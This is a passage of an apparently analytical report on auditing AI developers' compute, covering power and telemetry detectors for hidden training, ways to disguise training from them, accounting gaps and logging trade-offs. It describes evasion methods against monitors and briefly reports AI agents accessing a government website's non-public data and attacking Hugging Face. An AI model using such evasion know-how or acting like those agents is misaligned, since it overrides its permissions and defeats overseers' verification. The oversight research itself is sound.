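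The improvement is real but partly reflects hindsight, since Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for a disguise they already knew. They set its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule caused a few. Disguised training also ran 28 to 69 percent slower than ordinary training in the four models for which they report the slowdown.

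The study's biggest weakness for judging internal use is that its inference workload only processed prompts and never generated tokens. Generating tokens, like updating weights, consists largely of moving data in and out of memory, so its power pattern might resemble a weight update more than prompt processing does. The study did not measure how often the detector would confuse the two. The results also come from one card, and a verifier who wanted this much detail throughout a data centre would need a probe for every accelerator.

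### One meter for a whole site

Kimpson and colleagues tested a cheaper option, a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they used simulated power data. They based the training simulation on an earlier model that other researchers had fitted to published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against recorded traces.

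Their detector looks for the one-second rhythm. This is harder than it sounds because the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links get congested. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it wandered moderately. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
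2. For each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each possible rhythm.
3. Find the path through the pieces that follows the strongest rhythm without jumping around too much.
4. Raise an alarm if the average strength along that path is above a threshold.

This method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, however much the rhythm drifted, when the threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, so an electricity company's billing meter would be too slow.

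Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of them. A variant of one method worked better, hiding training in 73 percent of windows. But a verifier can combine weak evidence from many windows. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run, the detector caught 44 percent of the runs hidden this way within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would not have helped with nearly all of the remaining 13 percent.

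Hiding this well takes much more computing. In a small training experiment, the variant that hid the most needed 93 percent more to reach the same result, and another form of the same method needed 267 percent more. A company competing to finish a model first would hardly accept either increase. However, the experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, and Kimpson and colleagues don't know whether the increase would be similar for the largest models.

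More fundamentally, the meter detects a rhythm that other work can also produce. The researchers simulated five harmless loads with a similar cycle, and three more elaborate detectors classified each of them as training at least 97 percent of the time. They warn that bulk inference, such as running a model through a large set of test questions, may also have such a cycle. Developers do a lot of this internally, so an honest developer's tests of a new model could be mistaken for training. The simulation also leaves out training that doesn't synchronize its chips, and sites with enough energy storage to smooth out the power draw.

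The percentages from the three studies measure different things, so they don't show which instrument is best:

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Nine built-in counters, read once a second | Current probe on one accelerator | Power meter for a whole site |
| Evidence | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs in one machine | One H200 | Simulated power data |
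| Main result | 98.2% of readings classified correctly | 97% of recordings classified correctly | At least 96% of undisguised training detected |
| Against the hardest disguise | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Cost of disguises | Not measured | 28–69% slower training | 93–267% more computing for the two that hid most |
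| Could the operator forge the readings? | Yes, on today's chips | Not without tampering with the probe | Not without tampering with the meter |

### Why most alarms could be false

An accurate detector can still be wrong most times it raises an alarm, if the thing it looks for is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's detector flags 98.9 percent of the windows in which a chip is training (its recall), and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). If a share *p* of all windows contains training, the share of alarms that are correct is:

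0.989*p* / (0.989*p* + 0.0306(1 − *p*))

Suppose a verifier examines 10,000 windows from a cluster, 100 of which contain training. The detector flags 99 of the training windows and 303 of the 9,900 others, so only about a quarter of its 402 alarms are correct.

| Share of windows with training | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Share of alarms that are correct |
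|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

In the researchers' own tests, 97 percent of alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs were training. A verifier could not expect the same share of correct alarms from a cluster that is supposed to do only inference. If the cluster had 10,000 accelerators and the operator was honest, the detector would classify 28.8 million half-minute windows a day and raise about 880,000 false alarms.

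Because training runs last for hours or weeks, a verifier could wait for several alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 35,000 tries, and the detector would still catch 97 percent of training. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a job that resembles training in one half-minute will probably resemble it in the next. The verifier could also reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, though it would then miss more training, or by comparing neighbouring chips, since a large run should appear on all of them at once.

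On a research cluster, most alarms from a training detector would be correct but not very informative, because people train models there all the time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that experiments, failed runs and other development work took up 82 percent of the GPU time for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, while the final training runs took up 18 percent. A detector is therefore most useful where the developer has said that no training takes place.

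### Reinforcement learning

All three detectors look for something close to ordinary training. But developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, where much of the computing is inference because the model is generating attempts at practice tasks. After each weight update, the new weights go to the chips that generate the next attempts. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the phases of an update place different demands on the hardware.

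Estimates of the share that goes to generating attempts vary widely:

- Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49 percent of the time per training step, and 58 percent when the model wrote longer reasoning. Earlier measurements that they cite range from about 70 to over 90 percent.
- *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64 percent of the time for a model with 7 billion weights.
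- *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at up to 70 percent of computing resources when answers can be as long as 16,000 tokens.
- Morrison and colleagues found that generation used 87 percent of the energy in the final training stages specific to the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, whose attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens.

The share grows with the length of the attempts, so it is probably high for agents that work on a task for hours.

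Morrison and colleagues call the part of training that generates attempts "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". In their setup, some GPUs generated attempts and others trained on them. The generating GPUs drew an estimated 600 watts each, while the training GPUs drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for new attempts. A detector that classified each GPU separately would probably label the generating GPUs as inference. That label would correctly describe their computation, but a verifier who added up the results would count most of the energy from a training process as inference.

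If the same chips alternate between generating and training, each cycle can take many minutes. *SortedRL* reports that one round of generation with a leading 32-billion-weight reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues search for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds, and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings last only five seconds. Either method might detect the weight updates between rounds but would miss the longer cycle.

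Reinforcement learning may have a recognizable pattern of power use. *EfficientRollout* describes one round in which half of the attempts finished within about 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. An ordinary inference service would have filled the gap with new requests, but here the chips gradually ran out of work. Power should therefore tail off towards the end of each round and jump when the next one starts. Gholipour and colleagues point out that many newer systems overlap the phases to avoid this waste, which would make the pattern harder to find. The repeated delivery of new weights to the generating chips may be a better sign, because a finished model's weights don't change. None of the three detection studies lists a reinforcement learning run among its tests, so nobody knows how well either sign would work.

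For now, the developer's own records are a better way to identify reinforcement learning. If each inference-job record includes a hash of the weights, an auditor could see that the weights changed after every round. The scheduler could also record whether a job's output feeds a weight update. OpenAI evidently tracks this already, since it counted reinforcement learning hardware separately in the figures it published in August on its Astra models.

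Some inference contributes to training without being part of a training loop. Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer, with a different type of chip, to generate and filter training data. A perfect detector would classify that generation as inference, and no power reading could connect it to the training runs that later used the data.

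## Whether telemetry can reveal undeclared internal inference

If an engineer and a customer send the same prompt to the same model, the chip reads the same weights, does the same arithmetic and draws the same power. An auditor who could perfectly distinguish training from inference would classify both requests as inference but still not know which came from inside the company.

No published study appears to have tried to use telemetry to distinguish employees' inference from customers'. Researchers have mostly treated inference as the permitted alternative to training. Kimpson and colleagues, for instance, simulated a data centre whose declared workload was inference and tried to detect training that had replaced it.

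An auditor who could measure the energy each request uses would still need the server's records to find out whose request it was. Ansari found that providers routinely calculate what requests cost but that none sells a measurement of the energy each one uses, although the necessary meters exist.

Usage patterns would be poor evidence of internal use, even though employees may use models somewhat differently from customers. An engineer's agent might read a lot of code and work all night, for example, producing long prompts and a steady load. But many customers run coding agents too, and some of them are in other time zones. Such a pattern might still be a reason to ask the developer about it.

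That leaves the total. Telemetry can expose undeclared internal inference only by showing that the machines did more work than the developer declared.

### Subtracting the declared work

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which provides 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. An auditor subtracts everything the developer has accounted for:

| | GPU-hours in one day | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
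| Available | 2,400,000 | 100% |
| Billed customers | 1,500,000 | 62.5% |
| Declared training | 600,000 | 25% |
| Idle time and faults | 200,000 | 8.3% |
| Unexplained | 100,000 | 4.2% |

A gap of 4 percent can leave room for a lot of internal inference. If each GPU can generate 2,000 tokens a second, 100,000 GPU-hours are enough for 720 billion tokens. A developer that used a trillion tokens a day internally could fit nearly three quarters of a day's use into the gap.

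According to Scher and Thiergart, such accounting aims to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. This works much better for training than for inference. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent utilization, the unexplained GPU-hours would take almost two years to add up to 10^26 operations, the amount that makes a model subject to California's law. Harmful internal inference has no such compute threshold. If the overnight agent's 300 requests came to 3 million tokens, generating them would take one GPU about 25 minutes, or roughly one six-millionth of the cluster's daily GPU-hours.

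The size of the gap also depends on several uncertain figures, including the cluster's idle time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that idle time and maintenance typically hold large AI data centres' average power use to 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Power use isn't the same as GPU-hours, but a range of 20 percentage points suggests that an outsider would struggle to estimate a cluster's idle time to within four percentage points.

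The customers' share is easier to check from outside the log, because the developer's revenue should match the tokens it sold. Free users aren't invoiced, though, so an auditor would have to rely on the developer's count of their requests. The auditor also has to convert tokens into GPU-hours. If that conversion is off by 5 percent, the customers' share changes by 75,000 GPU-hours, and the unexplained part could be from 25,000 to 175,000.

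Some cross-checks are weak because the figures they compare aren't independent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's computing, compare it with the accelerator-hours on the bill, and report to the US Commerce Department twice a year. A provider that can't measure the computing directly may estimate it from the billed hours and a standard utilization figure. The estimate will then match the bill whatever the customer ran.

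A developer can also report a matching total but misstate how much computing went to each kind of work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that says 80 percent of its computing goes to inference and 20 percent to training, when its whole data centre is running one training run. Power readings might expose this lie, but not staff requests labelled as customer requests.

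An auditor may learn more from changes in the gap than from its size. An error in converting tokens to GPU-hours should stay about the same from week to week, as long as the developer keeps the same models and software. If the unexplained share rose from 4 to 9 percent just after the developer finished training a new model, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the extra machines were doing. They could have been doing something innocent, such as running a large batch of safety tests that nobody logged.

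### Estimating what the declared work should have used

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the computing that took place with what the operator declared. All three must account for variation in a chip's utilization (here, the share of its peak speed that it achieves), which can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent.

One method assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

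GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

The auditor has to assume high utilization, because an operator that is more efficient than assumed could use the time it saves for hidden work. But a high assumption penalizes honest operators. Suppose the customers' requests in the example ran at 20 percent utilization and the auditor assumed 25 percent. The auditor would accept only 1.2 million of the 1.5 million GPU-hours, so the unexplained part would grow from 100,000 to 400,000 even though the developer had hidden nothing more. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a level that similar clusters have reached in practice, and perhaps helping the operator to match it.

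A verifier can also use power or other measurements to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and compare that with the number the declared work required. This comparison is harder for training, which often repeats calculations to save memory, than for inference, which normally doesn't. However, the verifier has to know how much energy each operation takes.

The remaining method counts the hours in which a chip's power or network traffic matched the pattern expected from its declared work. A verifier could skip the conversion to operations, but would have to assume that different kinds of work produce different patterns.

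### How much hidden computing a power meter can rule out

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a chip could do without its total energy use looking suspicious. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the operator did the work it declared. A verifier would have to check the declared work another way.

The main difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an NVIDIA A100, the cost ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Several things affect it:

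- **Number format.** Calculating with 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than calculating with 8-bit numbers. This changed the cost by a factor of 13.5.
- **The numbers themselves.** Some values make more transistors switch than others do, which changed the cost by a factor of almost two.
- **Where the data is.** Fetching numbers from more distant memory takes more energy. The difference was only 4 percent in these tests, but it would probably be larger for work that depends heavily on memory.
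- **Voltage.** Chips need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control this on their hardware and estimated a factor of about 1.5 from other research.

The same energy reading can therefore come from a small number of expensive operations or a large number of cheap ones. Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter can't rule out:

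```
β = the smaller of:

    h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov  +  ΔE / (r_cov × C)

    (1 − h) × γ
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| C | Operations the chip could perform in the period at peak speed, in the declared number format | 312 trillion per second |
| β | Hidden operations the meter can't rule out, as a share of C | The result |
| h | Declared operations, as a share of C | 0.42 in the worst case |
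| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔE | Uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as idle circuits and cooling | 41.2 joules per second |
| γ | Peak speed of the hidden work's number format, relative to the declared one | 2 |

The upper expression is a limit on energy. If the declared work could have needed anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, the verifier has to accept the higher figure, and the difference could have powered hidden work. This slack grows with the amount of declared work. The lower expression is a limit on time, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

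The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both expressions give 1.16. Meter readings can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work is assumed to use 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones.

This is a cautious upper limit, since it assumes everything favours the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of tests that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity, so the real limit for a verifier who has a meter and knows the number format is between 0.41 and 1.16. Either figure is far too large to help find a 4 percent gap.

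### Which conditions a regulator could impose

The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more. In this table, each condition applies in addition to those above it:

| Condition | β | Could a regulator impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 | Yes, by requiring a declaration and checking samples |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, and observes the original chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 | It could require the re-runs, but nobody can yet reliably observe the clock |
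| Hidden operations need at least as much energy as those of two language-model workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 | No, because this is an assumption about the cheater |
| The rest of the chip's power use stays within the range for a chip in use | 0.059 | Not directly, but it could require trusted measurements instead |

Knowing the chips' clock speed matters most in the near term. Without it, re-running the declared work lowers the limit only from 1.16 to about 1. A regulator could order a developer to run its chips at a fixed speed, but would still need to confirm that it had complied. The chip could report its own speed, or an antenna might detect it from outside. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these options is ready for use.

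Re-running also works best on the same type of chip. The limit of 0.34 depends on the verifier's measurements transferring to the developer's hardware with a small error, an estimate based on tests of several A100s. With the larger error that Kimpson and colleagues consider for chips from different manufacturers, the limit would be about 0.54.

The assumption about hidden work is fairly reasonable for internal inference. Some of the operations that used the least energy in the tests only multiplied zeros, whereas employees want useful answers from a real model. Kimpson and colleagues also considered the assumption that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66. This assumption fits internal inference poorly because they chose it with training in mind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggests that inference is more likely to use a format such as 4-bit integers.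 The tests didn't include 4-bit work, which would probably use less energy and run faster, and so raise the limit.

If the best figure, 0.059, applied to all 100,000 GPUs in the example, the meter would still miss hidden work equal to the full capacity of 5,900 of them. Nobody has shown that the figure applies to a cluster. The measurements come from single A100s and use the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter, and Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for many chips together. They also used only total energy, so a verifier who studied how power changes from moment to moment might do better.

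### Comparing power with a recording of declared work

Scher and Thiergart's idea of giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code uses these changes. An inspector would record a chip's power draw during work known to be permitted, and later check only that the power draw was still similar. Anything unlike the recording would raise an alarm, so the inspector wouldn't need to anticipate every possible disguise.

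Kimpson tested this idea in November 2026 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a current probe to a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of idle time, inference, training and other work. He trained a program on recordings of the declared work, which consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating tokens. The program then examined new recordings in overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows did not resemble the declared work.

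The monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted five seconds to four minutes, and the typical delay before an alarm was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a busy server. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated tokens for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during token generation, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a cluster of 100,000. The tests also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, so a monitor for a commercial service would have to learn far more varied workloads.

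The monitor's reliability depends on the original recording, called the reference. Kimpson found that a bad reference could cause two kinds of failure. In one test, the reference contained only token generation, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Inspectors would notice this quickly. A corrupted reference was much more dangerous because inspectors would have seen no sign of a problem. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all of the hardest hidden training and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

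Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. When the reference was recorded in one session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of ordinary token generation from other days. An easy test would not have exposed the corrupted threshold, because the monitor still caught more than 99 percent of openly run training.

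All the hidden work in these tests was training. Kimpson didn't test undeclared inference that resembled the declared kind, and a verifier should expect such inference to pass. The monitor checks whether the chip's work looks like the reference, so if the reference contains a model answering customers, the same model answering employees will match it.

An undeclared model with an unusual design might still raise an alarm. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged all prompt reading, so it can distinguish some kinds of inference from others. It is unknown whether it can distinguish two large language models. A developer that serves many models would also have to include all of them in the reference, so fewer kinds of inference would probably look unfamiliar.

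The check should be more useful on a cluster that the developer says is idle or does only training, because any inference there would contradict that statement. A regulator could also require developers to run internal inference on separate machines with their own meter. The meter would measure the declared internal use directly, but it couldn't show whether employees were also using the customers' machines. Developers would also lose the savings from sharing hardware.

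### Public data on power use

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power capacity. Epoch AI's researchers do this from satellite images, building permits and company statements. They identify the cooling equipment, count the fans, and work out how much heat the building can remove, which is close to the power its computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

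Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power capacity for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. The largest site it lists, a data centre in Indiana that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has an estimated capacity of 1,037 megawatts, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Epoch AI also estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

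The bigger limitation for questions about internal use is that capacity figures don't show whether the 96 sites in the database run experiments, train models or serve customers. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know which company uses a site, or how much of it, because rental agreements are often secret. Its data could help an auditor notice that a developer had left a whole data centre off its list, but not find a few thousand undeclared GPUs inside a listed one.

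Official energy statistics will soon be more precise. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It asked 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area to report on at least one site each (EIA, 2026). On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of all data centres of at least 1 megawatt, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

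In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, EIA's administrator says the pilots collect data on annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation and the type of data centre. If the national survey collects similar data, an auditor could compare a site's yearly energy use with what the developer had declared. But annual totals wouldn't reveal activity that lasted only a few weeks, and a site's type wouldn't show how much of its inference was for employees. Europe's existing energy reports have the same weakness.

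Data from the electricity grid may be better for finding computers that a developer hasn't declared at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is sceptical about using it to identify AI facilities. A site with 10,000 H100 accelerators draws about 10 megawatts, but so do other large electricity users, so the size of the load doesn't show what it is for. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic because a hidden cluster, unlike most businesses, runs around the clock.

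Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s, with their cooling, would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and used the differences to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power. It eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 percent. Finding well-hidden clusters would take physical inspections. In many scenarios, the number needed would be similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the United States carries out each year.

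A cluster this small could matter for internal use. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, 16 GPUs could generate about 2.8 billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 900 tasks like the overnight agent's. If a developer had copied a model to an undeclared site, grid data might be one of the few independent ways to find it.

Parshall leaves detecting misuse of declared data centres to future work, which he suggests could combine grid measurements with meters inside a site to show that no power was going to hidden machines there. That would make it harder for a developer to leave GPUs undeclared, but would not show whether the declared GPUs were serving customers or staff.

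## Whether metadata is enough or content must be logged

The account name in an inference-job record can show whether a request came from an employee or a customer, which power readings can't. An auditor with trustworthy records of this kind may still ask for the prompts and outputs, which the developer will usually want to keep private. Whether the auditor needs them depends mostly on which rule the developer may have broken.

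### Five rules and the records that test them

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to follow five rules when it uses an unreleased model.

| Rule | Can metadata alone expose a breach? | What content would add |
|---|---|---|
| No use before a safety review | Usually | Whether requests labelled as tests were really work |
| Access for named staff only | Yes, if nobody shares accounts | Signs that somebody else wrote the prompts |
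| A cap on internal computing | Yes | Whether requests labelled as customers' came from staff |
| No unsupervised changes to training code | Partly, with the code repository's records | What changed, and whether the reviewer understood it |
| No use for a forbidden purpose | Almost never | The best available evidence of the purpose |

To check the rule about safety reviews, an auditor compares the dates of a model's inference jobs with the date the company approved it. But some jobs will always predate approval, because reviewers have to run the model to test it. If the testers have their own accounts, the auditor can still tell from metadata that an ordinary engineer used the model early, but not that a tester had it fix production code between tests. The records should also identify the model by a hash of its weights, because a team could retrain an approved model and keep its old name.

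Checking access is simpler. The auditor compares the accounts in each day's access log with that day's list of permitted staff. This fails if several people or agents share an account, or if an engineer on the list passes on requests from a colleague who isn't. A prompt might reveal who made the request, but giving every person and agent a separate account would be a better remedy than keeping everyone's prompts.

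An auditor can check a cap on computing just by adding up the recorded usage. Content would help if the developer had labelled staff requests as customers' requests, since a prompt about the company's own training code is unlikely to come from a customer. However, the auditor would have to read many real customers' chats to find such a prompt.

The rule about training code depends on what counts as supervision. The repository records who wrote each change, who approved it and when, so a change with no human approver is an obvious breach. Metadata can also cast doubt on an approval. A reviewer who approves 60 changes of 400 lines each in an hour has accepted almost seven lines a second and can't have read them. But if the reviewer spent 20 minutes on a change, an auditor would need to read the change and its comments to judge whether the review was any good. An agent can also affect training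 without changing the training code, for example by editing a data file, and then there may be no approval to check.

Metadata offers at most a hint that a model was used for a forbidden purpose. If the developer bans attacks on outside companies but allows its security team to practise on test systems, the inference-job records of an attack and an exercise could look the same.

### Recording actions without the conversation

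An auditor who needs more than metadata sometimes needs only part of the conversation. The command an agent ran, the file it opened and the address it contacted are content too, but they reveal much less than the surrounding text. In the security team's case, a record of the addresses would probably expose the attack on an outside company.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which internal uses they prohibit. Their examples are deploying code to production autonomously, accessing customer data without supervision, modifying the model's own weights and accessing GPU clusters. All of these are actions, so an auditor could look for them in tool-call logs without reading any prompts. A developer that wants outsiders to see as little text as possible should therefore write rules that prohibit specific actions wherever it can.

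OpenAI's search for its agents' past misconduct gives an idea of the records needed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), the company is searching 50 petabytes of records, month by month, for cases in which models changed websites or took actions involving passwords and other credentials. On September 29 it discovered that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and accessed non-public data on bushfires. A token count could not have revealed this. A list of the addresses the agents contacted would have narrowed the search, but most visits to a government website are harmless, so somebody also has to check what the agent did there.

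AI does much of this reading, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That would pay for a day of inference for about 830 researchers at OpenAI's median rate in August. A company of this size can afford to read everything in an emergency, but a regulator would want to use metadata first to decide what to read.

Actions don't always reveal their purpose. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be testing the company's defences or preparing to get around them. METR and Redwood Research needed transcripts to learn why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Checking compliance with rules about purpose therefore usually requires logged content, even though a model's written reasoning may not be the real reason for what it did.

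### What metadata gives away

Metadata is less sensitive than content, but developers still have reasons to protect it. A new version name in an access log shows that a new model exists, perhaps months before the company announces it. The accounts that use the model show who works on it, and a burst of activity from the security team at 3 a.m. suggests an incident.

Totals are informative too. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders who knew what share of internal inference went to models doing privileged work could better predict those models' capabilities, since a model can often do more with more computing per task. A rising share would also suggest that the company was automating more of its research. Regulators want the figure for these reasons, and a competitor would too.

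Charnock and colleagues think the rough public summaries they propose are feasible because companies already publish similar ones. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

A regulator could also receive codes in place of names. If the records listed "model 7" and "employee 212", an auditor could check the safety review, the access list and the computing cap without learning what the model was called or who used it. The developer would keep the key and reveal a name when the auditor found a problem. But the records would still show volume, so a sudden move of half the company's inference to model 7 would be obvious. Codes would also only partly protect employees, because a colleague could probably recognize a person from their working hours and projects.

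### What content exposes

A transcript of the overnight agent's work would contain much of the training code, because the agent read the code to find out why it was slow. It might also list explanations for the slowness that turned out to be wrong, which would save a competitor time. Someone who stole a year of such transcripts would have a fairly good account of how the company builds its models.

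If content were logged, engineers and other staff would lose privacy. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters now do most of their AI-assisted writing with its coding agent, so a complete log would include legal advice and job applicants' personal details. A lawyer might reasonably object that showing legal advice to an auditor could end its protection in court.

Internal prompts can also contain customers' data. Suppose a customer reports that the model gave a dangerous answer and sends in the conversation. If an engineer gives that conversation to an agent to investigate, the customer's text enters the internal log and stays there for as long as the company keeps its own prompts, even though the customer may have agreed to only 30 days of retention.

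Businesses care a great deal about data retention periods. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what more than 100 businesses told the company about retention. When they add another company that holds their data, they have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules that restrict who may see legal material, drug-safety reports or non-public information. An AI developer could avoid part of this problem by storing a customer's text once and putting only a reference to it in internal logs. After the stored text expired, the reference could no longer retrieve it, so an auditor would be missing part of the engineer's prompt.

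Agents' transcripts may contain passwords and access keys that still work. The developer can remove or replace these once it finds them, but it can't do the same for stolen research ideas.

### Ways to keep content without exposing all of it

The developer could keep the text and give an outside auditor only hashes, so that the auditor can later demand a particular record and confirm that nobody has altered it. The auditor would use metadata to choose which records to demand, such as those of the agent that changed the monitoring code. This limits what the auditor sees, but the developer can still read everything, so it doesn't protect employees who are worried about their employer. To protect them, the developer could encrypt the text with a key split between itself and an outside body, so that neither could read it alone.

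Keeping a random sample reduces the size of the archive, but has an unexpected effect with agents. Suppose the company keeps 1 percent of requests, and the overnight agent makes 300. The chance that it keeps at least one is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A 1 percent sample of requests would keep, on average, three from this task. Because agents typically resend the whole conversation with each request, the latest of the three would contain about three quarters of the night's work, unless the agent's software had shortened the conversation along the way. An auditor, or anyone who stole the logs, could therefore read far more than 1 percent of the text of long tasks. Sampling 1 percent of whole tasks instead would expose much less, but the company would have only a 1 percent chance of keeping any text from this one. Sampling whole tasks is therefore good enough for measuring how often staff break a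 rule, but it is a poor way to preserve evidence of what happened on a particular night.

Tiered retention keeps each kind of record for a different time. Developers could keep metadata for five years, records of agents' actions for 30 months, and full text for one year, with longer periods for accounts that can change training or monitoring code. The one-year period for text is a judgement, but under much shorter periods, text would have been deleted before companies discovered past incidents. Even if OpenAI's agents entered the New South Wales website as late as 30 June, the company took 91 days to notice. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January intrusion. A regulator would also need the power to stop deletion once it opened an investigation.

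Some text is too sensitive to leave the developer's premises, but auditors can read it there in a secure room. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments provide for a secure on-site environment. They also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address the fear that an assessor will take secrets to a rival. A secure room works well for reading a few hundred transcripts that an auditor has already chosen, but less well for finding them, unless the auditor is also allowed to run search software there.

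The remaining design exposes the least text. An automatic classifier scans everything, and the outsider receives only its flags. The classifier can detect only what it was built to detect, so if the text isn't kept, nobody can search it later for something else. Nor can anyone check whether a flag was right. Keeping the text of flagged sessions makes it possible to check the flags, but not to search the unflagged sessions for something new.

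### Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for customers

In August 2026 the two companies appeared to disagree about whether they need to keep text for safety monitoring. The question was about customers' use of their models, and neither company's policy governs what it records about its own staff. Still, this apparent disagreement is the best public evidence on how far flags can replace content.

Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5, including for business customers used to immediate deletion. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company accepted "real risks to our business success" but considered retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span several requests. A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quoted Anthropic's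 promise, from its support page, to use the data only for safety and not to train new models on it.

On August 19 OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, for customers with "zero data retention", meaning that OpenAI keeps none of their prompts or outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
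2. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, and not just within each one.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the text.
4. The customer can investigate the full alert, and may choose to show OpenAI the relevant text, for example to appeal against a decision.

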